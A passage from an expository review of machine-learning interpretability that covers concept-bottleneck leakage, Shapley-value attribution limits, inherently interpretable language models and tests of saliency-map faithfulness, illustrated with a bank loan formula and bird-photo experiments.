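Developers may not notice leakage because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes one test for it, which is to predict the answer using only the concepts least related to it. If the model's values for those concepts predict the answer better than the true values do, the model's values are leaking information.

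### Recent attempts to fix leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training only requires each number to contain its concept, and never requires it to leave anything else out. They add a penalty for any information about the picture beyond the concept. To measure leakage, they check how far a model's internal values reduce uncertainty about attributes that aren't among its concepts. With the strictest penalty, they found:

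| Pictures | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, strict penalty | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy, strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scenes (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

In the simple scenes, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts that contain very little information about shape. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect score therefore came almost entirely from leakage, and those concepts alone support an accuracy of about 24.9%. The fix worked there, but on everyday photographs the strictest penalty removed hardly any leakage and lowered accuracy by three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is difficult on varied data.

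A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain the answer.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage. Experts can rarely list every concept a task needs, and a model that uses only an incomplete list will be inaccurate. Given 22 bird concepts instead of 112, a model with little leakage identified 47.6% of birds, while a model that also had 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%.

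Users' corrections often don't change such models' answers, because the models can get the answer from the unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. This pushes the model to use the named concepts for what they contain and the unnamed values for the rest. After this training, correcting concepts improved the answers. The model's five largest weights for each species also shared an average of 4.3 entries with those of the low-leakage model, close to the 4.5 shared by two low-leakage models. Without the penalty, the average was only 2.0.

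But the five largest weights don't show how much 500 smaller ones add up to, and the unnamed values account for about 26 points of accuracy here. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that when the list is incomplete, the low-leakage model explains no more and is much less accurate. That argument is good for a birdwatcher who wants the right species and a way to correct mistakes, but weak for a lender who must tell an applicant the main reasons for a refusal, because those reasons may be among the unnamed values.

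In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) keeps yes-or-no concepts and tries to recover the lost accuracy. Most earlier models treat concepts as independent, so telling the model that a bird has a black crown doesn't affect what it predicts about the throat. Park's model also learns groups of pictures, each with its own typical combination of concepts. Suppose a bird is equally likely to belong to a mostly black group, where 90% have black crowns and 90% have black throats, or to a pale group, where both figures are 10%. If a user confirms a black crown, the probability that the bird belongs to the black group rises from 50% to 90%. The probability of a black throat then rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

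Park's model identified 72.4% of birds, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck. After five corrections, those figures rose to 96.9% and 76.8%. But the labels are set for each species, not each photograph, so each correction gives the model information about the species even if the photograph doesn't show it. Corrections based on what a birdwatcher can see would probably help less. Park reports that the model doesn't leak, but its answer is an average over possible sets of concepts, weighted by their probabilities, so the network's confidence can still affect the result.

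### Useful patterns that people cannot name

All these models need someone to list the concepts, but networks also use patterns that nobody has a word for. Programs that process text often represent a word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) describes one position in this list where "pear" has a high number. The words with the highest numbers in that position were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", which have no obvious connection to each other or to pears.

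One way to test whether a number matches a human concept is to show people the five words that score highest on it, plus an intruder. In "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet", the intruder is obviously "quickly" because the other words are parts of a house. When people can't find the intruder, the number probably doesn't match any concept they have. The test can't show whether the number is useful to the model.

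In images, some useful patterns are too faint for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and picked a new class at random for each. They altered the pixels very slightly until a trained network assigned the new class, then relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, the results looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "ship".

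They trained a new network on only these photographs and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs. In a second version, every photograph of a given class got the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly. It could only have learned to do this from the faint alterations, so they must contain patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

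Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran responded in 2019 with adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful about normal photographs, so some adversarial examples are just errors in one network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues found that the faint patterns are much less useful when networks learn without labels, which suggests that they are partly shortcuts for one kind of training. People may also notice these patterns to some extent. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of subtly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even though neither looked like a cat.

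If a network uses such patterns, an explanation in terms of ears and fur may be plausible but unfaithful. LIME could correctly identify the patch with the ears as important even though the network is responding to a faint texture in that patch.

### Teaching people the model's concepts

The remaining option is to teach people the patterns that a model uses. The best-known attempt involves AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internals by searching for directions, or weighted combinations of internal values, that scored higher along the line of play it chose than along a worse one.

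They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in new positions. To check that the concepts were new, they also required them to fit AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar ones, and then attempted new positions. All four improved, which is encouraging because the concepts had no names and the players learned only from examples. But four players is a small sample, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice. A player could also choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason, without having learned its concept.

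In *Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, Ayonrinde (2025) makes a general case for teaching people new concepts. A good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and well communicated, but Ayonrinde argues that research on networks' internals has concentrated on faithfulness and neglected the other two. Translating a concept that people lack into familiar ones will lose something, and restricting the model to familiar concepts may make the model worse. Ayonrinde therefore proposes expanding the person's vocabulary, either before the explanation or during it through a kind of Socratic dialogue. Communication then runs both ways, and people might also learn something useful about the subject.

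Research on memory gives some support for this. Sokol and Vogt note that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, but that repeated exposure lets them group new information into chunks they can recall as single items. A radiologist who uses the same model every day could learn a few new concepts this way. Someone refused a loan sees only one explanation, so they would still need it in familiar terms such as income and debt.

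## When can an after-the-fact explanation stand in for the model?

An explanation in familiar terms helps a refused applicant only if it is also faithful to the bank's model. When Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed research on language in 2020, they found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers were using tests of their own, which rested on three assumptions they rarely stated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
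- A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

None of these assumptions is strictly true. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Most papers used the assumptions to prove a method unfaithful by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive, because an explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so there will always be inputs on which the two differ. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

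They also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps people. A tool could highlight random nouns and verbs when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using the tool would soon get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

### Outputs, responses and steps

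An explanation can match a model's outputs, its responses to changes, or its internal process, and each is harder to match than the one before.

Suppose every past applicant owed half their income. The bank's formula is s = 3a − 2b, where a is income and b is debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It gives each of these applicants a score of 2a, so an outsider's explanation, "s = 2a", matches every output on record. An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $20,000 scores 8 under both formulas. But if that applicant pays off the debt, the bank's score rises to 12 while the outsider's stays at 8.

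An explanation that correctly gives one applicant's score and the effect of every possible change to income (a) and debt (b) must give the right score for everyone, because changing those two numbers can turn any applicant into any other. It may still be wrong about how the bank calculates the score. One program might compute 3a − 2b directly, while another first computes u = a + b and v = a − b, and then 0.5u + 2.5v. The two programs respond identically to every change in income or debt. But if an engineer fixes v at zero inside the second program, the score for an applicant with a = 5 and b = 2 drops from 11 to 3.5, whereas the first program has no v to fix. With a correct account of the steps, a reader could predict both this drop and the response to any change in the inputs by following the steps through to the output.

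An after-the-fact explanation is enough for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying, as long as it correctly describes how the program's output would respond to those changes. An engineer who has to repair the program needs to know the steps it follows to produce that output.

### The same attribution for opposite rules

Feature attributions often don't describe how a model responds to changes in its inputs, though they appear to. Many of them use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. The popular method SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players.

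To calculate a Shapley value, start with every input at a baseline value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. For n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

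Suppose a bank considers only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether they have a guarantor. An AND rule requires both, while an OR rule requires at least one. An applicant with both gets the loan, so the output is 1. The baseline is an applicant with neither, for whom the output is 0.

| Order of switching on | AND: change from job | AND: change from guarantor | OR: change from job | OR: change from guarantor |
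|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The job and the guarantor each get 0.5 under both rules. If the guarantor pulls out, the output falls by 1 under AND and the applicant loses the loan, while under OR the output doesn't change.

The attribution correctly shows that the two inputs together account for the whole difference between this applicant and one with neither, and that they contributed equally on average. It doesn't show what would happen if one input changed, because that depends on how the inputs interact, which a single number for each input can't express. The loan formula doesn't have this problem because its inputs don't interact. With a baseline of zero, its Shapley values are the same 15 and −4 found by removing each input.

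### Why some attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result. It covers SHAP and also Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. Both methods have two properties:

- They are complete, which means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
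- They are linear, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

The theorem concerns questions about what a model does when one input moves a little, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise a score. It has two assumptions. The input must vary continuously, with a baseline that includes values outside the range in question. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. (The job and the guarantor are yes-or-no inputs, so AND and OR only illustrate the problem.)

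The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways but have the same attribution. In a simple case, the score depends only on income, the baseline is an income of zero, and straight lines join the points.

| Income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 |
| $40,000 | 9 | 11 |
| $50,000 | 10 | 10 |
| $60,000 | 11 | 9 |

An applicant who earns $50,000 gets an attribution of 10 − 4 = 6 for income under both models, although earning slightly more would help under A and hurt under B. Any rule for interpreting the 6 must treat the two models alike, so the chance that it recognises A plus the chance that it recognises B can't exceed 1, which is no better than flipping a coin. The same construction works for any attribution and any two local behaviours, because we can bend the lines however we like far from $50,000.

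This result undermines some practical conclusions that people have drawn from Shapley values. In 2021, Ruishan Liu and colleagues studied the eligibility criteria for cancer trials and concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on their measure of survival. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow. If a model's score at an income of $50,000 equaled its score at the baseline, income would get a Shapley value of zero no matter how steeply the score changed around $50,000.

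The theorem describes the worst case, and a bank's real network may behave much better than model B. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case errors in a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For some ordinary baselines, the attribution at x = 1 and the curve's slope had opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They also found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in nearly all their experiments on trained networks.

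The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because they behave the same way everywhere. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient for small enough changes, since the gradient depends only on the model's behaviour at the point being explained. For larger changes, the most dependable approach is to run the model again with different inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues derive a formula by which five runs at random values would detect this about 92% of the time. But the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark on an x-ray, they estimate about 20,000 runs.

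### No approximation is best everywhere

An explanation can also be right about the case it explains and wrong about others. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original model in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ in how they measure the error and in which neighbourhood they use. LIME switches inputs off, as when it hides patches of a photograph. Integrated Gradients scales all the inputs down together, and SmoothGrad adds random noise to them. Two methods can therefore disagree about an applicant without either being wrong, because they describe the model's behaviour in different neighbourhoods.

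No choice of neighbourhood is best for every purpose. For example, a straight-line explanation can only approximate a model that outputs a² for inputs a from 0 to 4. The line 2a − 1 is within 0.01 of the model's output between a = 0.9 and a = 1.1, but at a = 4 it gives 7 instead of 16. The line 4a − 2 has the smallest maximum error over the whole range, 2, but at a = 1 it gives 2 instead of 1.

Han and colleagues call the general result a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the permitted kind can achieve over all inputs, which is 2 in this example. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. This is because every permitted explanation has an error of at least d for some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. The theorem assumes very little, mainly that the measure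 of error is zero exactly when the explanation and the model agree.

If the model is of the permitted kind, d is zero and the theorem does not limit how accurate the explanation can be. For example, a linear explanation of the loan formula can be right for every applicant. As a minimum standard, Han and colleagues therefore require that a method be able to recover a model exactly if the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. For other models, the theorem does not establish how far away the explanation fails or whether any real applicant is in that neighbourhood.

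*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines what a reader can learn from one explanation. The reader starts with all the functions the model might be and rules out those that don't give the prediction they have seen. The explanation is informative if it lets them rule out more. Common methods don't give informative explanations unless the reader can assume that the model is simple, or that small changes to its inputs have only small effects. The paper also includes an informal conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple. If that is right, these methods work least well on complicated models, which are the ones people most want to explain.

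### Must an imperfect explanation mislead?

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes after the fact. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would equal the model, and people could use it instead. So any explanation worth having alongside the model must be wrong somewhere, and the reader may not know where.

This is a good argument against a surrogate that claims to describe the whole model, but it doesn't rule out narrower claims. "With the same debt, an income of about $53,300 would have been enough" is true of the bank's formula for one refused applicant, and the bank still needs the formula for everybody else. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, so a linear explanation can match them exactly near most inputs even though it fails further away.

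Fleisher replies to a broader form of the argument, the "rationalization objection", which holds that a post-hoc explanation probably gives people little understanding because it works differently from the model and matches it imperfectly. Babic and colleagues, writing about health care in 2021, called this "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because the same things are true of many good scientific models.

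Fleisher thinks LIME's linear models can help people understand a network despite being partly false, as simplified models do in science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ignores the attraction between gas molecules, which the van der Waals equation includes, but students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite. These falsehoods make a model simple enough to follow, show which factors hardly matter, and remove effects that would hide the one of interest. When LIME greys out the background of a cat photograph, it falsely treats the background's influence as exactly zero, which shows the reader that the background made no important difference.

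But the reader learns something true only if the background didn't matter. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails because they have measured gases. People who use LIME often have no such check, and LIME can make something the network relies on look irrelevant, as it did in the wolf example when the snow was replaced with its average colour.

Fleisher agrees that these explanations need the same kind of support as scientific models, and admits that many don't yet have it. LIME and SHAP, for instance, may pick out different inputs as the most important for the same decision. In one way this support is easier to get than in physics, because anyone with access to a network can run it thousands of times and compare the results with the explanation. Fleisher's reply therefore rebuts the claim that imperfect explanations can't give real understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular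 explanation does.

Some purposes leave less room for useful falsehoods. Fleisher says that if a bank owes an applicant its reasons for a refusal, those reasons should be the ones that drove the decision. An explanation that left out some minor factors might still be acceptable, but one that gave a false reason would not.

### Building the explanation into the model

Another option is to train a model so that its explanations are faithful from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They require three attributions for anything it writes:

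- Input attribution identifies the tokens in the prompt that mattered, based on how the output would change if a marker meaning "nothing here" replaced each one.
- Concept attribution gives the contribution of each concept to the output, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for.
- Training-data attribution finds the training passages that are most similar to the output in the model's own terms. It doesn't claim that these passages caused the output.

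They define faithfulness by two conditions. "Agreement" means that the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. "Validity" means that the model's training covered interventions of that kind. Validity is needed because a model's response to something absent from its training, such as a photograph with grey holes in it, may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

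Steerling learns by filling in hidden tokens, so it has plenty of practice with the "nothing here" marker. For the concepts, the team built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. They then added a bottleneck just before the output, where the model's internal state is the sum of three parts: named concepts k, unnamed concepts u that it learns for itself, and a remainder ε. The last step is linear, so the score for any token y splits exactly:

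score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

W_y is the list of parameters for y. The team limited the final model to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time so that a person could read the result.

The split is exact, but it covers only the end of the calculation. It shows how much each concept added to the output, but not how the earlier layers computed those concepts. Madsen and colleagues say they aren't claiming that people can understand the entire model. They report that concepts accounted for 87.6% of the output before the final round of training, but that figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones by three to one. They kept the remainder because the model was much less capable without it.

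The input attributions have a different weakness. Madsen and colleagues define them by the effect of removing a token but compute them with Integrated Gradients, using the marker as the baseline, and the two methods can give different values. If an output is the product of two inputs that both equal 1, removing either one changes the output by 1, but Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.5, as Shapley values do for AND. A baseline used in training makes the comparison more meaningful but doesn't guarantee that the values agree.

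An early version of Steerling shows what can happen without validity. The researchers tried to steer its writing by strengthening chosen concepts inside it, but about a third of the concepts had no effect, however much they were strengthened. The model hadn't been trained with such interventions, and steering improved after the researchers added short training phases that included them.

Adding the concepts seems to reduce capability modestly, though the loss is hard to measure. The team trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concepts, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. The concepts shifted the trend by a small, fixed amount, and the measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. Steerling itself averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, average 57.8%. The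 gap is wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling averages 33.6% on six benchmarks and five such models average 45.4%. Steerling's smaller amount of training computation probably explains much of the gap. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same computing power, so it can't show how much the concepts reduce capability at full scale.

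### Equally good models with different explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that training happened to produce. Madsen and colleagues point out that two models can be equally accurate and still have contradictory attributions for the same input. If income and savings nearly always rise together, one training run might produce a model that relies on income, and another might produce an equally accurate model that relies on savings.

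*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order). A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the core proof. One way to avoid the conflict is to give up completeness and rank income and savings as tied.

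Madsen and colleagues respond by using the same list of concepts, "nothing here" marker and additive form for every training run. Explanations of different models then share a vocabulary, but they may still disagree, since one model could rely on income and another on savings. This needn't matter to an applicant, who wants to know about the model that refused them, but it should matter to an economist, because an explanation that would change with another training run is poor evidence about who repays loans.

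### When a proxy is good enough

Jacovi and Goldberg asked for a way to decide when an explanation is faithful enough to use. Deciding this requires specifying the question and the range of inputs, then measuring the explanation's error, because an explanation can do well on one question or range and badly on another.

A good example is the small tree that an outsider offered in place of the bank's formula. The tree refuses anyone with a debt above $30,000 or an income below $40,000, while the bank's cutoff is a score of 8. Incomes from $10,000 to $100,000 and debts from zero to $50,000, both in steps of $10,000, give 60 possible applicants.

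| Question | Applicants | Tree's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Will the bank approve them? | All 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Will the bank approve them? | The 40 who owe $30,000 or less | 2 (5%) |
| Will the bank approve them? | The 20 who owe more | 10 (50%) |
| Would they get the loan if they paid off their debts? | The 10 who owe $10,000 to $30,000 and whom the bank refuses | 3 (30%) |

A charity could reasonably use the tree to guess which clients with modest debts the bank will accept. But a debt adviser shouldn't use it to advise those same clients, because it wrongly implies that people who earn $30,000 can't get a loan by paying off what they owe.

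For a large network, people have to test an explanation on a sample of inputs. If it correctly predicts the network's output for all 300 inputs chosen at random from the stated range, they can be 95% confident that its error rate in that range is below 1%. The result doesn't apply to other ranges. Even when the average error rate is low, the errors may cluster around the cutoff, where a small mistake is enough to change the decision.

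People who can run the model often don't need a proxy. To find out whether a higher income would have helped a particular applicant, the bank can change the income and run the model again. A proxy is more useful for seeing a pattern across many cases, or for people who have no access to the model. Those people can't measure the proxy's error, so the bank or an auditor would have to measure it and publish the result with the explanation.

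## What happens when explanation methods are tested against the model?

People can check a small decision tree by counting its wrong predictions, but a feature attribution for a photograph is harder to check. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map that colours each pixel by its importance, and nobody has a list of the pixels that mattered to compare it with. Since 2018, researchers have tried to test attributions without such a list, mainly by scrambling the model, removing the pixels a method ranks highest, and planting a cue they know the model uses.

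### Scrambling the model's parameters

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that, at a minimum, an attribution that describes what a model has learned should change when the model's parameters are replaced with random numbers. They randomised networks layer by layer, from the output down to the input, and drew a new heat map at each stage. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

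The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, a coarser map calculated from a late layer of the network, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a photograph without using a trained model.

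Integrated Gradients had mixed results, and the bank's loan formula shows how this can happen. For 3a − 2b with a baseline of zero, the method multiplies each input by its parameter, so the applicant with a = 5 and b = 2 gets 15 for income and −4 for debt. Swapping the parameters changes these to −10 and 6. Both signs flip, but income still has the larger magnitude because it is the larger input. Similarly, the outline of a bird in a photograph stayed visible in the maps after many layers were randomized, although the correlation between the signed values dropped to zero almost immediately. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily have missed the change.

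Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's parameters, but argue that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. A method scores better when its maps from before and after the parameters are randomized are less similar, so random noise would score best. The gradients of deep networks look rather like noise, which may be part of the reason they score well.

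Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues then replaced patches of photographs with blurred copies to see which patches affected the output. In this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients, though it had ranked below both in the randomisation test.

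Their point about lower layers is convincing for networks that are only partly random, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Perhaps edges often matter to image networks, so a map of the edges can show fairly well which patches affect the output but still be useless for finding out what a particular network has learned.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on this task.

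Researchers still use the test in 2026, but they expect less of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised.

The result of a test can depend on how the similarity between maps is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a network's built-in heat map before and after full randomisation. The cosine similarity was 0.963, where 1 means the maps are the same apart from scale. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, and chance alone would give 10%. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, if one map gives two patches 5 and 4 and another gives them 4 and 5, the cosine similarity is 0.98, even though the maps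 rank the patches in opposite orders.

### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

A more direct test is to remove the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how much the network's accuracy drops. But a network may fail on a damaged photograph simply because it has never seen one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar damage rather than lost information.

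They therefore proposed "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test photograph, replace the top share with the average colour, train five new networks from scratch on the result, and average their accuracy. If a method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall a long way. These are the results for Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, with 90% of the pixels gone:

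| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% |
| At random | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 56.08% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over 15 noisy copies) | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (the same, but squared before averaging) | 12.40% |
| VarGrad (variance over the noisy copies) | 9.23% |

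The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest hardly reduced accuracy. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than chance. Results were similar on ImageNet and a collection of food photographs.

One weakness of this test is that the retrained network isn't the one the method explained. Suppose income and savings predict repayment equally well and the bank's model uses only income. An attribution to income is correct, but it would fail the test, because a model retrained without income can use savings instead and be just as accurate. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs, and remove different shares of the pixels, hoping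 to see a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant ones are gone.

The retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, the network can learn from the bird-shaped hole.

The most serious criticism is that the test's results depend on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023; revised version at a 2026 workshop) ran the test on bird photographs, removing 90% of the pixels in two random ways that used no information about a model. Retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle.

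Song and colleagues then blurred the heat maps of several methods, or spread out their peaks, before ranking the pixels. This can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, depending on the kind of blurring and the version of the test.

Hooker and colleagues argued that when accuracy drops, the original network very probably used the missing pixels. The random rectangles show that a drop can have another cause. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, so part of their lead may come from the shape of the regions they removed.

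### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model that they know relies on a particular feature. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds' appearance did not predict the labels. They then altered every photograph that had one particular label, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colours. Any network that was right more than 95% of the time had to be relying on the alteration, and 70 of the 100 networks they trained were that accurate.

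A faithful heat map of these networks should put nearly all its importance on the altered area. None of the five methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of the importance on the altered area when that area covered 40% of the image. The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that a network had relied on the absence of one. A watermark's absence is a real reason for a prediction, but it leaves nothing in the photograph to highlight.

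Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods in cases where the user doesn't know about a spurious cue. They pasted a hospital's tag onto hand x-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other x-rays switched the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

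When x-rays had the tag, these networks' maps did highlight it. Four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match with a map of the tag alone. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that didn't rely on the tag, so a highlighted tag could easily be a false alarm. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods detected it reliably.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend models that identify dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the models might rely on an irrelevant cue. These are the median ratings for a model that did rely on one:

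| What people saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, including the cue | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had no warning. The fall in ratings from 4 to 3 suggests that the explanations raised some doubts, but 3 is only the midpoint of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave a sound model a 3. In the wolf experiment, many more students mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. This was probably an easier case than most, because snow is easy to see and to recognise as irrelevant.

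Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heat maps respond to what a network has learned or to whatever stands out in a photograph. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was no longer a clue.

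All five methods tested highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area of the photograph, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. An earlier study had become a standard success story for heat maps because one method highlighted a photographer's watermark that a network was using to recognise horses. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the method might have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not been using it.

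Some of this highlighting may be correct, because watermarks can affect a network trained without them. The networks trained that way fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the photographs where most dogs and few cats had a watermark. But the networks in the first group depended on the watermark far more, and the maps hardly showed that difference.

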